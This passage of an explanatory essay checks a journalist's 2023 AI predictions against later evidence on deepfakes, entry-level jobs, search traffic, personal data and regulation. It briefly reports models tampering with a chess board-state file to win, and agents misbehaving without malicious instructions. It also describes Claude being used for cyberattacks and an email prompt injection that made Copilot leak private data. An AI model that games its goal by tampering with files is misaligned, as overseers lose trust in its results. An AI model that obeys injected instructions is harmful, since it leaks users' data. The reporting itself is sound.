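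None of this settles whether chatbots have minds. Science Quickly returned to the question after Bushwick had left, in the episode *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness*. Host Rachel Feltman introduced the subject as a chatbot that appeared to believe it might have become conscious. A chatbot's statements about its own awareness are weak evidence either way, because its training data includes a lot of human writing on consciousness.

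### Misuse and misbehaving agents

The kinds of misuse Bushwick described in May 2023 became common. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In early 2026, Science Friday discussed fake images of Venezuela's captured president, Nicolás Maduro, and the chatbot Grok's images of real people in clear bikinis, generated without their consent.

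People are not very good at spotting such fakes. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR on tests by Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist, in which people correctly told real videos from AI-generated ones about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did worse on the real videos than on the fake ones. Farid's explanation was that viewers can point to a flaw in a fake, but can only note the absence of flaws in a real video. He expected liars to benefit, because people would be less likely to believe real videos of abuse and corruption. Bushwick worried that people would believe false things, but her May list of dangers did not include the doubt about real videos that Farid found.

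Bushwick's distinction between AI acting on its own and AI used as a tool is harder to apply to hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, with a few successes. The attackers chose the targets and were using AI against other people, as Bushwick had feared. But Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and it did so without step-by-step direction.

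The bank example also has real counterparts. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, told language models to win at chess against a very strong program. Some tampered with the file that stored the position of the pieces instead of playing on. OpenAI has since published cases from its own work in which agents misbehaved without any malicious instruction. These accidents don't fit obviously into Bushwick's contrast between what AI does on its own and what people do with it, because the developers intended no harm and the misbehavior didn't require the models to have a grand aim of their own.

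Those accidents are far less severe than extinction, and Bushwick's ranking has held up as a forecast of which harms would come first. But it doesn't show which danger is more serious, because researchers can count fraud victims, while the absence of a catastrophe by 2026 is little evidence of what more capable systems might do. Accidents with today's agents still make the bank example less hypothetical than it was in 2023.

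### Later remarks on AI risk

Bushwick's other broadcasts on AI were mostly about trust and deception. On 28 April 2023, between the two podcast episodes, she guest-hosted Science Friday's *Why Do Humans Anthropomorphize AI?* (2023). She brought up "techno chauvinism", the data journalist Meredith Broussard's term for the assumption that technology does a task better than people can. Her guest, the media scholar David Gunkel, recalled that Socrates had expected writing to lead the young astray. He was fairly confident that society would work out how to live with language models as it had with writing. His comparison is more reassuring about misplaced trust than about systems that can act by themselves, which writing cannot do.

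In the early 2024 Science Friday segment on Sora, Bushwick said it was "nearly impossible" for anyone but an expert to tell its videos from real ones. She may have exaggerated slightly, given Farid's later figure of 70 percent. That April she interviewed Broussard for New Scientist's *Meredith Broussard on trusting artificial intelligence* (2024). Broussard argued that there is no such thing as trustworthy AI, and gave biased mortgage algorithms and facial recognition as examples. Bushwick had made a similar remark in May 2023, when she said people could never really trust a language model's answers.

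In August 2024 Bushwick discussed the advantages and drawbacks of making machines seem human as a guest on UX Magazine's *How Human Should AI Agents Really Be?* (2024). She also helped review the year's science, including the surge in AI, on Science Friday's *A Look Back At 2025 In Science* (2025). No later statement by Bushwick about human extinction has turned up, so the May 2023 episode remains the best source for her view on it.

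## Jobs, publishing, personal data and regulation

### Work: the arguments of 2023

In May 2023, Bushwick was more worried about people losing their careers than about extinction. In an episode that month with Bose, she granted that AI could take over dull tasks such as answering email or turning a planning document into slides. Bose did not see the problem. Bushwick replied that the employer would benefit from the extra productivity. Workers would not necessarily get a raise, and a company whose staff got more done could fire some of them. She thought AI could automate the simple code that entry-level programmers write, and noted that it already produced formulaic news about sports results and market movements.

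Bushwick did not expect AI to write as well as a professional journalist, but she argued that some companies would not need it to, because "a mediocre but super cheap imitation of human creativity might just be good enough." She imagined a publisher that uses AI for first drafts and pays people a lower salary to edit them, even though bad drafts take a lot of work to fix. Her argument is stronger than one that depends on AI matching human writers, since it requires only that employers and customers accept mediocre work.

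Her inference that higher productivity means fewer jobs is less secure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. Suppose AI doubles what each programmer can produce and the price of software halves. Companies need 50 percent more programmers if customers then buy three times as much software, but 25 percent fewer if customers buy only one and a half times as much.

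Bushwick asked Joseph Stiglitz about new jobs that summer. He said that AI would create some jobs but that "there will be more jobs lost", mostly in routine white-collar work such as copyediting. He did not expect AI to work unsupervised. Somebody had trained ChatGPT on his data, and when he tested it with questions a journalist might ask, about half the answers were reasonable and three were completely wrong.

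Stiglitz was more worried that AI could help employers further weaken American workers' bargaining power, which he said was already low. He wanted the government to keep the economy close to full employment and retrain people for new jobs. He also suggested lowering the standard workweek from 40 hours to 30 or 35, with overtime pay beyond that. When Bushwick, who had covered a large trial of the four-day week earlier that year, asked how companies could be persuaded to accept lower profits, Stiglitz thought it might take regulation.

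A shorter week spreads the remaining work among more people, but to earn the same in 30 hours as in 40, a worker needs a third more per hour. The plan therefore works only if workers receive the gains that Bushwick expected employers to keep. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok making a more optimistic version of the argument, that less work could mean a shorter week or a longer retirement. The headline equates 40 percent unemployment with a three-day week. Both reduce total hours by the same amount, but unemployment at that level leaves two fifths of workers without wages.

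Euronews covered the interview, repeating Stiglitz's forecast of net job losses and his pessimism about inequality. It added a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI put the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs at risk, but left out Stiglitz's most concrete proposal, a shorter work week. Scientific American also printed the interview in its December 2023 issue.

Bushwick interviewed Brian Merchant, then the technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, in *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, a Scientific American episode from late summer 2023. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century. Merchant argued that many of them loved technology and attacked only the machines that factory owners used to cut their wages and force them into factories. They won some raises in the first six months, before the state crushed the movement and hanged dozens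 of them.

Merchant called the parallels with generative AI "uncanny". In both cases, he said, the machines could not yet do everything their promoters claimed, but employers could still use the threat of automation to push wages down. Bushwick made the comparison with copywriters, programmers and illustrators in her questions. Merchant said people are "completely justified" in resisting, as San Francisco protesters did when they disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

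Merchant expected Hollywood's striking writers and actors to do better than the Luddites, because they had unions. Bushwick and Bose had covered the strike in Scientific American's *Here’s Why Actors Are So Worried about AI*. In it, Hany Farid said he could clone Bushwick's voice from two minutes of audio with a $5-a-month service, and Bushwick said she understood why actors were striking. Farid also thought that studios might create entirely artificial performers, and that cheap tools could eventually let amateurs compete with the studios.

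Merchant was right about the unions. The contracts that ended the 2023 strikes barred studios from treating AI as a credited writer and required an actor's consent and payment for a digital replica. An artificial performer like the one Farid described appeared in 2025, when a production company introduced an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood and the actors' union objected.

### Jobs and wages by 2026

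The most detailed data on entry-level work come from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at US companies that use the payroll firm ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

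Bushwick's entry-level programmer was a good example. The 2025 version of the same study found that employment of software developers in this age group had fallen almost 20 percent from its late-2022 peak. But she had talked about companies firing people, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were mainly hiring fewer young workers.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, but several findings point toward it. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

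Graduates' records show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, rates college majors by how much of their recent graduates' typical work could be exposed to AI. Among new graduates from the most exposed majors, employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Part of the drop came from a shift into lower-paying sectors, including shops and restaurants. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) considers this some of the strongest evidence so far that AI is adding to graduates' trouble in the job market, but notes that earnings in the most exposed group had weakened before ChatGPT and that a correction in technology hiring had begun.

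Figures for white-collar work as a whole are weaker evidence of AI's effect on jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. A comparison with the earlier trend can't separate the effects of these from those of AI, and the trend might not have continued anyway.

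The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* is more skeptical, concluding that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates. It notes that fewer of them work in jobs that don't require a degree than in the years after the Great Recession. But those years were unusually bad, and an average over all graduates can hide serious damage in a few fields. AI is probably one reason young people find it harder to start careers in programming and similar work, but nobody has shown how much it contributes.

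Researchers also disagree on whether employers have kept the gains by holding down pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 where workers used AI heavily, and no detectable effect on employment. This closely fits Bushwick's and Merchant's arguments. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with employment adjusting rather than base pay. The two studies cover different workers and measure AI use differently. Edlich and Slok also found the largest wage effects among low earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

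AI could plausibly create work. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, many of them in health care, construction and management. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The report contradicts Stiglitz on the number of jobs but supports him on the need for training.

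Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting large productivity gains from AI, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. Displaced workers can find other jobs, so this is not a forecast of 10 percent unemployment.

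Stiglitz had become more specific about the danger by March 2026. He told Fortune that AI investment accounted for about a third of the previous year's US growth and was a bubble. Gioino (2026), in *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI ‘reallocation’ era arrives*, reports his fear that the bubble could burst while AI was displacing workers, with no large retraining programs to help them. He compared this to the Great Depression, when farms needed fewer workers but the country had no way to move the rest into other jobs until the Second World War. In the long run he expected AI to assist people more than replace them. He said a plumber, for example, could use it to diagnose a leak but would still be needed.

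Stiglitz's political argument had also sharpened. In Gioino (2026), *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*, he accused the "tech bros" of promoting AI while weakening the government that would have to manage the transition. In July he and other Nobel laureates signed a statement about AI and the economy, according to The Decoder. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Brynjolfsson among the organizers. The statement, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), mentions both "large-scale job displacement" and "major gains in living standards" as possibilities, so people could sign it without sharing Stiglitz's 2023 view that AI would destroy more jobs than it created.

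### Search and publishing

Much of Scientific American's web traffic came from people who clicked links to its coverage in Google search results. In May 2023 Google had just demonstrated a search engine that placed an AI-written answer above the links. Bushwick expected many people to read the answer without clicking a link, and Bose added that publications would then lose advertising revenue.

In Bushwick's worst case, the surviving publications would fill their sites with cheap AI-written articles, and Google's AI would draw its answers from those articles. She pictured the internet as a wasteland with "AI tumbleweeds blowing around", but said this was only a possibility.

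In the October episode, *The State of Large Language Models*, Leffer gave a small example: a Google result that said an egg could be melted and explained how. The text came from a ChatGPT-generated answer on the question-and-answer site Quora, and Google's search algorithm had promoted it to the top of the page. Bushwick called it "such a perfect example" of why people worried about AI in search. It illustrates only part of her forecast, because Google's system quoted a bad page rather than writing a new answer from it.

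Later measurements support her prediction about clicks. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to a Google page with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference.

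Publishers have also lost visitors. Chartbeat analytics data published by the Reuters Institute in January 2026 showed that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites had fallen by about a third in a year. Google disputed that its AI answers were depriving websites of traffic, and said in August 2025 that the total clicks it sent to websites were fairly stable. Both could be true if clicks moved from news sites to other sites.

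In a later paper on the same problem, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) argue that AI answers take visits and revenue from the people who produce information, while making poor content far cheaper to produce. Good reporting then declines, leaving AI with worse material to draw on. They write that the danger is greatest when AI is good enough to ruin publishers but not to replace their investigations. They propose that AI companies pay for the content they use, and that digital taxes help fund high-quality media. Because their argument comes from a theoretical model, it shows how Bushwick's worst case could happen but is not evidence that it has.

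AI-written text can also affect the training of new models, which the NPR podcast Short Wave covered in *When AI Cannibalizes Its Data*. In a 2024 study in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data and eventually produced nonsense. Later experiments found that mixing the new text with the original human data, which developers can keep, largely prevented this. Bushwick's version of the problem is harder to avoid because a search engine needs current pages to answer questions about current events.

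### Personal data

In the October episode, Leffer asked why she should let Bard read her email. Bushwick answered that when users gave the chatbot access to Gmail and Google Drive, Google promised not to train future versions of Bard on this content, show it to human reviewers or sell it to advertisers. Meta had said it would not train on users' content "for now", in Bushwick's paraphrase, and Amazon had just announced that it would train a model on some conversations with its Alexa assistant.

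Bushwick thought that giving any new service access to personal information created another opening for leaks and hacks. When Leffer asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, she said it was too early to tell. Her warning about hacks was sound. In 2025, security researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out a user's private data without the user clicking on anything. An assistant that reads email has to process text from strangers, and it can mistake that text for instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

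The hosts swapped roles for Scientific American's *Generative AI Models Are Sucking Up Data from All Over the Internet*, which aired around Halloween. Bushwick interviewed Leffer, who had done the reporting. Leffer explained that programs called crawlers follow links between pages and record what they find, and that scrapers then download it. They can collect almost anything a search engine can display, including old blogs, voter registration databases and employee biographies. Private social media posts are harder to reach, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had admitted to training on public posts there.

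Bushwick asked why anyone but writers and artists should care, since the information was already online. Leffer described an artist who found a photograph from her medical file in LAION, a database used to train image generators. The artist had refused permission to share it. Bushwick asked whether this violated the federal medical privacy rule, HIPAA, and Leffer said it was illegal. However, HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it could apply to whoever disclosed the photograph but would not normally apply to LAION.

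Scientific American's companion article *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models* explains why personal information is difficult to remove. Californians and Europeans could already ask companies to delete their data, but the Stanford researcher Jennifer King said AI companies ignored the requests or claimed that nobody could prove where the data came from. Deleting a photograph from a training set would not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and retraining from scratch could cost tens of millions of dollars. Websites could post a notice asking scrapers to stay away, but scrapers could ignore it.

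### Regulation

Bushwick commented on AI policy and interviewed people about it, but did no sustained reporting on it. The Scientific American archive of her work contains no series on bills, regulators or court cases. ChatGPT's editorial on its own regulation was mainly a demonstration of the program. In the May episode, Bushwick said she was "really glad" that lawmakers in Washington and Brussels were considering limits on AI. But she doubted that Congress would follow through, because it had warned about data privacy for years without passing a law.

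Her doubts were justified, as the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on privacy or AI as of December 2026. House Democrats held a listening session on AI policy as late as July 2026, according to Guggenheim. Congress has passed narrow measures, including a 2024 law that bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

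States have done more. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and another requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Courts have dealt with some of the copyright disputes that Bushwick mentioned. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The settlement does not cover people whose photographs or old blog posts were used as training data.

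The European Union's AI Act, the broad law that Bushwick hoped for, entered into force in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, were originally due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. The summary lists major datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, so it is more useful to a publisher than to someone looking for their own medical photograph.
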